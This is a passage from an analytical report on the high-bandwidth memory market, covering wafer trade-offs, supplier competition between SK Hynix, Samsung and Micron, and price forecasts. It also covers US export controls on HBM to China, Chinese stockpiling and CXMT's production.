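| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 22% | 9% | 2.9 to 1 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 to 1 |

These ratios are slightly below Micron's, perhaps because some ordinary DRAM comes from older production lines that fit fewer bits on a wafer. A ratio of three to one looks about right. The rise in HBM's share of wafers from 22 to 30 per cent would leave a tenth fewer wafers for phones, PCs and servers, unless the makers add capacity.

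The trade also affects which product earns a maker more. If a wafer yields three times as much ordinary DRAM, HBM has to sell for about three times as much per gigabyte to bring in the same revenue, and for more than that to cover the extra cost of stacking. HBM passed the threefold mark in the second quarter of 2025, when HBM3E cost more than four times as much as DDR5, according to I-Connect007's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*. Ma and Patterson found that HBM's cost per gigabyte rose 1.35-fold from 2023 to 2025 while that of ordinary DRAM fell.

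Then ordinary DRAM prices soared. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) reported that server DRAM contract prices rose 64 per cent in the second half of 2025 and forecast a further 270 per cent rise in 2026. Together that would be a sixfold rise in eighteen months. HBM prices couldn't follow, because makers and buyers set them once a year. According to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025), Nvidia had opened talks for 2026 in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power.

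In 2025, HBM's high margins drew capacity away from the rest of the memory market, but this had partly reversed by mid-2026. By the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of server DDR5 brought in more money than a wafer of HBM. According to Korean press reports in June, SK Hynix was slowing its conversion of lines to HBM4 and moving capacity to ordinary DRAM (Chiang, 2026, *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push*).

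### SK Hynix's lead and Samsung's return

SK Hynix was Nvidia's main supplier of HBM3, from 2022, and then of HBM3E. In its 2026 market outlook, the company cited Counterpoint Research estimates that it had 62 per cent of HBM shipments in the second quarter of 2025 and 57 per cent of HBM revenue in the third. Samsung had trouble getting Nvidia's approval for its HBM3E. It had to adjust its process and send new samples before beginning limited shipments, according to a report summary from GII Research.

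HBM4 gave Samsung another chance. JEDEC's standard requires 8 gigabits per second per pin, but in 2025 Nvidia asked for more than 11 for its Rubin GPU. The makers had to revise their designs and submit new samples, which delayed volume production. In June 2026 TrendForce reported that Samsung had been first to complete validation and had begun shipping in the second quarter. SK Hynix had problems synchronising the interface, which pushed its mass production to the third quarter, and TrendForce significantly cut its forecast of the company's HBM4 shipments for the year. Micron was little affected because most of its HBM capacity was still making HBM3E.

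SK Hynix has since caught up at least in part. Industry sources said it started supplying Nvidia with 12-layer stacks in volume in late June (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp*). In October the company expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both volume and revenue during the fourth quarter (Evertiq, 2026, *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030*). By November it was in talks to buy more bonding, cutting and inspection equipment for a plant in Cheongju, which could add more than 20,000 wafers a month when full (권, 2026, *AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다*).

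Nvidia's own change to Rubin may have helped. The original target of 22 terabytes per second across eight stacks would have required 10.7 gigabits per second per pin. The revised target of 19.2 terabytes per second requires only 9.4 gigabits per second per pin, and SK Hynix reportedly certified its stacks at 10. A reasonable guess is that Nvidia lowered the target so it could use more of the available stacks.

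SK Hynix still leads, but by a smaller margin. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) quotes Counterpoint's revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026: 50 per cent for SK Hynix, 33 for Samsung and 18 for Micron (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding). SK Hynix's share is comparable with its 57 per cent of revenue in late 2025, but not with the 62 per cent figure, which measured shipments. The investment bank UBS had predicted that SK Hynix would supply about 70 per cent of Rubin's HBM4 in 2026. Hart repeated that forecast in October, but it dates from before the delay and now looks too high. Samsung aims to double its HBM shipments in 2027.

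### How short is supply?

SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 104.6 trillion won ($78.1 billion), up 32 per cent from the previous quarter, according to Ganglani (2026), in *SK Hynix says memory shortage will last through 2030*. Operating profit was 83.3 trillion won, or about 80 per cent of revenue, which shows how much buyers will pay for memory. Evertiq attributed the growth mainly to server DDR5, so the results reflect a general DRAM shortage more than a specific shortage of HBM.

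SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. It profits from shortages and so has reasons to predict them, which makes its contracts better evidence than its forecast. Long-term agreements with 14 large customers cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. They typically last five years, with prices that follow the market within an agreed range. In July its parent group and Nvidia also signed letters of intent, which usually commit the parties to much less than a contract does. The letters include next-generation memory and are part of a partnership the two companies valued at more than $500 billion (Chen, 2026, *SK Hynix and Nvidia strike long-term deal to co-develop next-generation HBM*).

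The most repeated price forecast for 2027 is a rise of 121 per cent. Hart credits it to the *Korea Economic Daily* and applies it to HBM4 contracts, saying a 36-gigabyte stack will go from about $600 to $1,300. But the figure had appeared about three weeks earlier, on 29 September, as a TrendForce forecast for the average price of all HBM (박, 2026, *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*). That average rises partly because buyers are moving to newer, more expensive generations, so the price of the same stack could rise by less.

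Other forecasts vary widely. In August TrendForce predicted that HBM contract prices would rise by 70 to 140 per cent and noted that some long-term agreements cap further increases. Analysts quoted the same day in TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) expected a rise of more than 50 per cent. Moon (2026), in *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027*, reported that Samsung's prices would probably more than double.

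Much of the increase would be HBM catching up with ordinary DRAM. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* found the two selling at nearly the same price. If the price of ordinary DRAM stayed the same, a 121 per cent rise would make HBM a little over twice as expensive per gigabyte. But if a wafer yields a third as many gigabytes of HBM as of ordinary DRAM, a wafer of HBM would bring in less revenue, which gives the makers a strong argument in price negotiations.

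Buyers are already requesting HBM for 2028. According to Meritz's enquiries in August, Broadcom expected to need 35 to 40 billion gigabits in 2028, Nvidia 30 billion, Google 20 billion and AMD 10 billion. The total of 95 to 100 billion gigabits would be enough for more than 40 million Rubin GPUs. Market researchers had forecast about 55 billion for the entire market.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Broadcom helps design Google's TPUs, so the two companies may be counting some of the same chips. If all of Google's demand were also in Broadcom's figure, the total would fall to 75 or 80 billion, still well above the forecast. Buyers who expect rationing also tend to ask for more than they need.

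### The case for a glut

Memory makers have to commit to factories years in advance, and they all tend to build at once when prices are high. If the new capacity arrives together, or demand weakens first, prices collapse. In early 2023 the industry had 31 weeks of memory in stock, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* (2025), and less than three years later memory was short. Past collapses have made companies cautious about building, which helps explain the present shortage. "Everybody's very concerned about overcapacity," the analyst Ben Bajarin told Tom's Hardware.

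Forecasters have been poor at predicting turning points in HBM prices. In November 2025 TrendForce expected contract prices to fall in 2026. As late as February, its *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) described slowing growth, rising inventory and a market correction. By June TrendForce was predicting that prices would multiply in 2027. Forecasts of scarcity through 2030 deserve the same caution as the earlier forecasts of a correction.

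New supply is coming slowly because a factory takes more than three years to build. SK Hynix planned to have its M15X factory at full capacity by the end of 2026 and expects the first phase of its Yongin site to enter full operation in 2027. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend 800 trillion won on four more memory factories in south-western Korea, according to *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다* (박, 2026). Meritz's analyst expects money spent now to raise output only from the middle or end of 2028, and Hwang also considers 2028 the likely turning point (*Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, 2026).

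A fall in demand could end the shortage sooner. TechInsights expected the United States to account for 97 per cent of HBM demand in 2026, most of it from a few companies building AI datacentres. In late October SK Hynix's shares were just over 50 per cent below their mid-year peak, even after rising 10.9 per cent on the day it reported record results. Investors feared that delays in datacentre construction and doubts about returns would slow AI spending. The Bank of Korea warned that South Korea's exports could be up to $100 billion lower than it had forecast if American technology companies cut back.

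The wafer trade-off would make such a slump worse, because lines that switch from HBM back to ordinary DRAM produce about three times as many bits. On TrendForce's figures for 2027, if HBM's share of wafers fell from 30 per cent back to 22, the supply of ordinary DRAM would rise by 11 per cent without any new factories. An HBM surplus could therefore become a general DRAM surplus within months.

*Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), a CSIS analysis, lists both shortages and future overcapacity among the risks of the boom. Long-term contracts reduce the risk of overcapacity, and TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* argues that memory is becoming less cyclical because most HBM is not a commodity. But in October, contracts still did not cover nearly half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028, and contract prices can still change. A shortage seems likely through 2027, but from 2028 a glut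 is at least as plausible as continued scarcity.

### What limits accelerator output now?

Nvidia's plans for Rubin Ultra, Rubin's successor, are the best evidence that memory is the limit. Nvidia originally designed it with 12-layer stacks of HBM4E, the next version of HBM4. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reported that Nvidia had begun to consider 8-layer stacks and ordinary HBM4 as well, because of the DRAM shortage and doubts about when HBM4E would pass validation. In October, Samsung and SK Hynix were aiming to ship 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia in volume from the second quarter of 2027 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*).

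An 8-layer stack uses two thirds as many DRAM dies as a 12-layer stack, so the same supply of dies makes 50 per cent more stacks. Each GPU needs the same number of stacks and the same packaging work with either kind, so 8-layer stacks would not yield more GPUs if packaging were the only limit. TrendForce treats the choice as a trade between memory per GPU and the number of GPUs shipped, which makes sense only if DRAM dies are scarce. Buyers would pay 10 to 20 per cent more per gigabyte for 8-layer stacks, because each still needs its own base die but holds less memory.

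Cost is another motive, since a shorter stack is cheaper overall. TrendForce expected memory, including flash, to take 68 per cent of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, up from 47 per cent in 2026. With total spending up by half, spending on everything else would fall by about 9 per cent. That would be strange during a building boom, so the 68 per cent may be too high, but even a smaller rise would give buyers reason to economise on memory.

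The evidence on packaging is weaker. Hart, relying on reports from April, wrote that TSMC's advanced packaging lines were fully booked until at least mid-2027. Full order books show that packaging is tight, but they don't show whether more packaging would produce more accelerators while HBM is short. In November, *엔비디아 루빈 공급망 '이중 병목'설…삼성·SK HBM4에 두산 기판 소재까지* (이, 2026) described reports that volume shipments of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems would slip to the first half of 2027. Industry sources blamed both HBM supply and poor yields of the package substrate.

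Power limits how many accelerators customers can install, but it affects production only if they postpone orders. So far, they are instead competing for memory two years ahead. The evidence best supports HBM as the limit on accelerators planned for 2027, and the supply of DRAM wafers as the limit on HBM. For the Rubin systems due now, the substrate may be as important a limit as HBM.

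## Export controls on high bandwidth memory

Chinese buyers of HBM face US export controls as well as the worldwide shortage. Chinese companies design their own AI chips but have relied on imported HBM. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence for sending HBM to China, in order to slow China's efforts to produce its own advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) sets out the requirement.

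### The December 2024 rule

The rule identifies HBM by its memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack (GB/s) ÷ area of the stack (mm²)

Exporting memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre requires a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, every HBM stack then in production exceeded that figure, while ordinary DRAM chips have far less bandwidth than HBM. The bureau chose bandwidth density over total bandwidth so that the control would still apply if a chip designer used more, smaller stacks. The control applies whether or not the memory follows JEDEC's standards.

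Most HBM comes from South Korea, so the control depends on the "foreign direct product" rules. The United States uses these rules to claim authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. Samsung and SK Hynix use American equipment, so they need a US licence to ship HBM from their Korean factories to China.

The licence requirement covers shipments to China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. It also covers shipments elsewhere if the seller knows that the buyer has its headquarters or its ultimate parent company in one of those places. Applications for such buyers face a presumption of denial, meaning the bureau will normally refuse them. Applications for foreign-owned companies operating in China have a presumption of approval.

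An exception allows some older HBM to be exported without a licence if its bandwidth density is below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed allied country, such as South Korea. It must sell directly to the company designing the chip that will use the memory, and ship directly to the site that will package the two together. Distributors and Chinese facilities that produce advanced chips can't take part. The finished chip generally has to stay below the US performance limits for AI processors.

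The remaining conditions depend on who owns the packaging site. An American or allied site must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the designer. Any other site must send the finished chips back to the seller, who counts the stacks in them. If more than 1 per cent are missing, the seller must resolve the discrepancy before shipping any more, or report it to the bureau within 60 days. A designer that other US rules bar from receiving the goods, such as Huawei, can't use the exception.

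Which thresholds each generation exceeds depends on the area of its stacks. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* pointed out that the areas used for the thresholds were unclear. For illustration, the table assumes a stack area of 110 square millimetres for every generation, which puts the two thresholds at 220 and 363 gigabytes per second.

| Generation | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Density at 110 mm² (GB/s per mm²) | Result for a Chinese buyer |
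|---|---|---|---|
| HBM1 | 128 | 1.2 | Below the control |
| HBM2 | 256 | 2.3 | Exception possible |
| HBM2, revised | 307 | 2.8 | Exception possible |
| HBM2E | 461 | 4.2 | Presumption of denial |
| HBM3 | 819 | 7.4 | Presumption of denial |
| HBM3E | 1,254 | 11.4 | Presumption of denial |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 18.6 | Presumption of denial |

The results for the newer generations don't depend much on the assumed area. An HBM2E stack would have to be larger than 140 square millimetres to qualify for the exception, and an HBM3 stack larger than 248. The results for the older generations are less certain. A revised HBM2 stack smaller than 93 square millimetres would be too dense for the exception, and HBM1 stacks were much smaller than the assumed 110, so their true density was higher than the table shows.

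The rule also restricts machines for making TSVs if they can etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 microns per minute and with less than 2 per cent variation. At 7 microns per minute, a hole 50 microns deep and 5 microns wide would take about seven minutes. The bureau chose these figures to separate high-volume advanced packaging from older processes. A second entry covers the "reveal etch", which removes silicon from the back of the wafer to expose the TSVs.

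### The H20 and the H200

The control on HBM applies to stacks sold on their own. If a manufacturer packages HBM with a processor and the product's main function is processing, the bureau classifies the whole product as a processor. In December 2024 the limits for processors concerned only arithmetic. The main limit was on total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A finished accelerator could therefore have any amount of memory bandwidth, provided its arithmetic was slow enough.

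Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, performed 16-bit arithmetic at about 15 per cent of the H100's speed. But its HBM delivered 4 terabytes per second, more than the H100's 3.35. The H20 was therefore weak at training and prefill but strong at decode, where memory bandwidth limits speed.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the bandwidth of its links to other chips. Intel reportedly told its Chinese customers that a chip would need a licence if it had at least 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 1,100 of input and output bandwidth, or 1,700 of the two combined. A 70-billion-parameter model stored in 8-bit numbers could generate at most 57 tokens per second for one user on an H20, but only 20 on a chip with 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth.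 In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had assured it that it would grant licences for the H20.

The H200 is a much stronger chip, essentially an H100 with 141 gigabytes of HBM3E and 4.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The bandwidth limit is just above the MI325X's 6,000 gigabytes per second and excludes Nvidia's B200, which has 8,000.

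To get approval, the exporter must show that the sales will not delay American customers' orders or take foundry capacity from chips for the United States. Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips first, and the new policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States on their way to China.

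A Chinese company therefore has some chance of approval if it applies for HBM3E inside an H200, while the bureau would normally refuse it the same stacks on their own. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), an AI Frontiers commentary that favours tighter controls, gives a rationale for this difference: Chinese companies that can buy American accelerators have less reason to buy Huawei's, and withholding the stacks makes it harder for Huawei to catch up.

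### The rules in December 2026

The 2024 control on HBM stacks is still in force. The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and mainly concerns data centres outside China that provide computing power to Chinese companies. Its data-centre control does not cover HBM stacks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The control of Korean HBM depends on the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which the new rule keeps.

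The December 2024 rule used a temporary licence to let companies from outside China keep sending HBM to China for assembly, testing and similar work until 31 December 2026, with limits on where the finished products could go. The licence's status is harder to establish because it was in a paragraph whose wording came partly from October 2023 amendments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official February 2025 copy of the text, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736*, carried a note that those amendments were effective only until 1 January 2026.

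The amendments then expired on schedule, according to the government's log of regulatory changes, eCFR's *Recent Changes* (2026). In a May 2026 copy of the regulations, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736*, the whole paragraph is blank and marked as reserved. The November 2026 rule did not amend that part of the regulations. So the bureau does not appear to have extended the temporary licence, which seems to have disappeared a year early, perhaps by accident. This probably has little practical effect, because the companies that used the temporary licence are not Chinese-owned and can apply for individual licences with a presumption of approval.

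Another rule, currently suspended, would extend the restrictions on Entity List companies to affiliates in which they own at least half. The list names foreign firms that need special licences to receive US goods. The suspension was due to end in November, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027.

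### Stockpiles and Chinese production

According to AI Frontiers, the US government signalled for nine months that controls were coming, and in that time Huawei and the internet company Baidu bought 6 million HBM stacks from Samsung. Chinese companies reportedly bought another 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the date when sellers had to comply.

AI Frontiers estimated that these 13 million stacks would be enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, which use eight stacks each. That assumes every chip works. At the 70 per cent packaging yield that the same article uses for chips with Chinese memory, the stockpile would be enough for about 1.1 million. That is still a large reserve, so Huawei's accelerator sales after the controls began don't by themselves show that China can make HBM.

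Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would use its own HBM. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that Huawei was shipping this memory without naming the manufacturer, and that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. Until someone establishes where Huawei's DRAM dies come from, its HBM is weak evidence of Chinese manufacturing capacity.

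In February 2026, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, was developing HBM3 and making HBM2, which Korean companies first produced in 2016. By October, it planned to start producing HBM3E within two months, although only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips worked, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. Those figures come from a Reuters report cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026).

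CXMT has since begun limited production of HBM3E, after sending samples to two Chinese chip designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this "risk production", a trial run before a process is fully proven, and gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production.

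A low yield greatly increases the number of wafers needed to make HBM. CXMT has to make between 2.3 and 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix for each one that works. If yield were its only disadvantage, CXMT would give up roughly 7 to 10 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM for each gigabyte of HBM, instead of the usual three.

Estimates of Chinese output are correspondingly shaky. In February, AI Frontiers estimated that China would produce about 7 million "dies" in 2026, mostly HBM3, enough for 600,000 accelerators comparable to Nvidia's H100. These figures are consistent only if "dies" means complete stacks. If each stack needed eight of those dies, 7 million would be enough for fewer than 80,000 accelerators. AI Frontiers called its estimate highly uncertain, and it now looks too high because no Chinese maker had reached volume production by late November.

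### Prices and diversion

Some HBM reportedly still reaches Chinese buyers in breach of the controls, but the reports rest on anonymous sources and nobody has a reliable figure for the quantity. According to AI Frontiers, the research firm SemiAnalysis thought one early breach had ended but expected more attempts, because foreign HBM is much better than what China can make. AI Frontiers also described the bureau's enforcement staff as badly short of resources.

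One smuggled HBM3E unit now costs $4,000, up from a few hundred dollars last year, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína trükkös módszerrel kerüli meg a HBM-tilalmat* (2026). If a unit is one stack, the memory for an eight-stack accelerator would cost $32,000. Outside China, a newer and faster HBM4 stack sells under contract for about $600.

The worldwide shortage could explain part of the price rise, but not why Chinese buyers are paying more than six times as much as others. If the reported price is roughly right, too little HBM is leaking into China to meet demand, and the controls are keeping it scarce there. A single figure from anonymous sources isn't conclusive, though, and black-market prices include a premium for the seller's legal risk.

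### The debate over the controls

AI Frontiers argues that the shortage of HBM limits how many advanced chips Huawei can make, and therefore China's ability to surpass the H200. The reported price and CXMT's yields support that view. But HBM is the tightest limit on Chinese AI chips only if Chinese factories can make more processors than they have memory for, and the article gives no figures for processor supply. HBM may not have been the tightest limit in 2025, since millions of stacks were in stock, but it is more likely to become so as the stock runs down.

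Supporters of controls also want to close several gaps. The 2024 rule did not cover machines for hybrid bonding, which joins dies without solder bumps and makes thinner stacks possible. It also exempted equipment makers in Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments have their own controls. The United States left CXMT off the Entity List after Japanese lobbying. AI Frontiers recommends adding CXMT to the list, pressing the Netherlands to end servicing of chipmaking machines already in China, and announcing future controls with very little notice. It cites an estimate that CXMT has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, which would mean the equipment controls have not yet had their full effect.

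One objection to the controls is that they speed up the industry they are meant to hold back. CXMT went from HBM2 to limited production of HBM3E in less than a year. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) linked the company's decision to start production despite low yields to China's memory shortage and restrictions on equipment imports. According to *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026), the controls are also pushing CXMT towards custom 3D DRAM as an alternative to HBM.

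China wanted its own chip industry long before 2024, but the controls on HBM make it easier for Chinese memory makers to sell theirs. A company with CXMT's yields could hardly compete with SK Hynix in an open market, but it can sell to Chinese designers who have few other sources and will pay far more. The controls on equipment, however, make it harder for CXMT to expand and improve its yields. The combined effect is probably less HBM in China for the next few years and a stronger Chinese HBM industry after that. How long the supply stays lower depends mostly on how effective the equipment controls remain.

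The leaks are a weaker objection to the controls. Stockpiling did far more damage than any known diversion, and it happened because sellers had months of warning and then four more weeks to ship. That is a reason to introduce controls faster, but it doesn't show that controls on HBM can't work.

The controls also reduce Korean companies' sales. Samsung lost customers that had bought 13 million stacks, and Sohail warns that cautious Korean suppliers could also miss the market for custom DRAM. For now the loss is small, because Samsung and SK Hynix can sell all the HBM they make to other customers. The Next Platform noted when the rule came out that memory China couldn't buy would be available to Nvidia, AMD and others. The loss would be much larger in a glut, when Korean makers would have unsold HBM and CXMT might be able to supply the Chinese market by itself.
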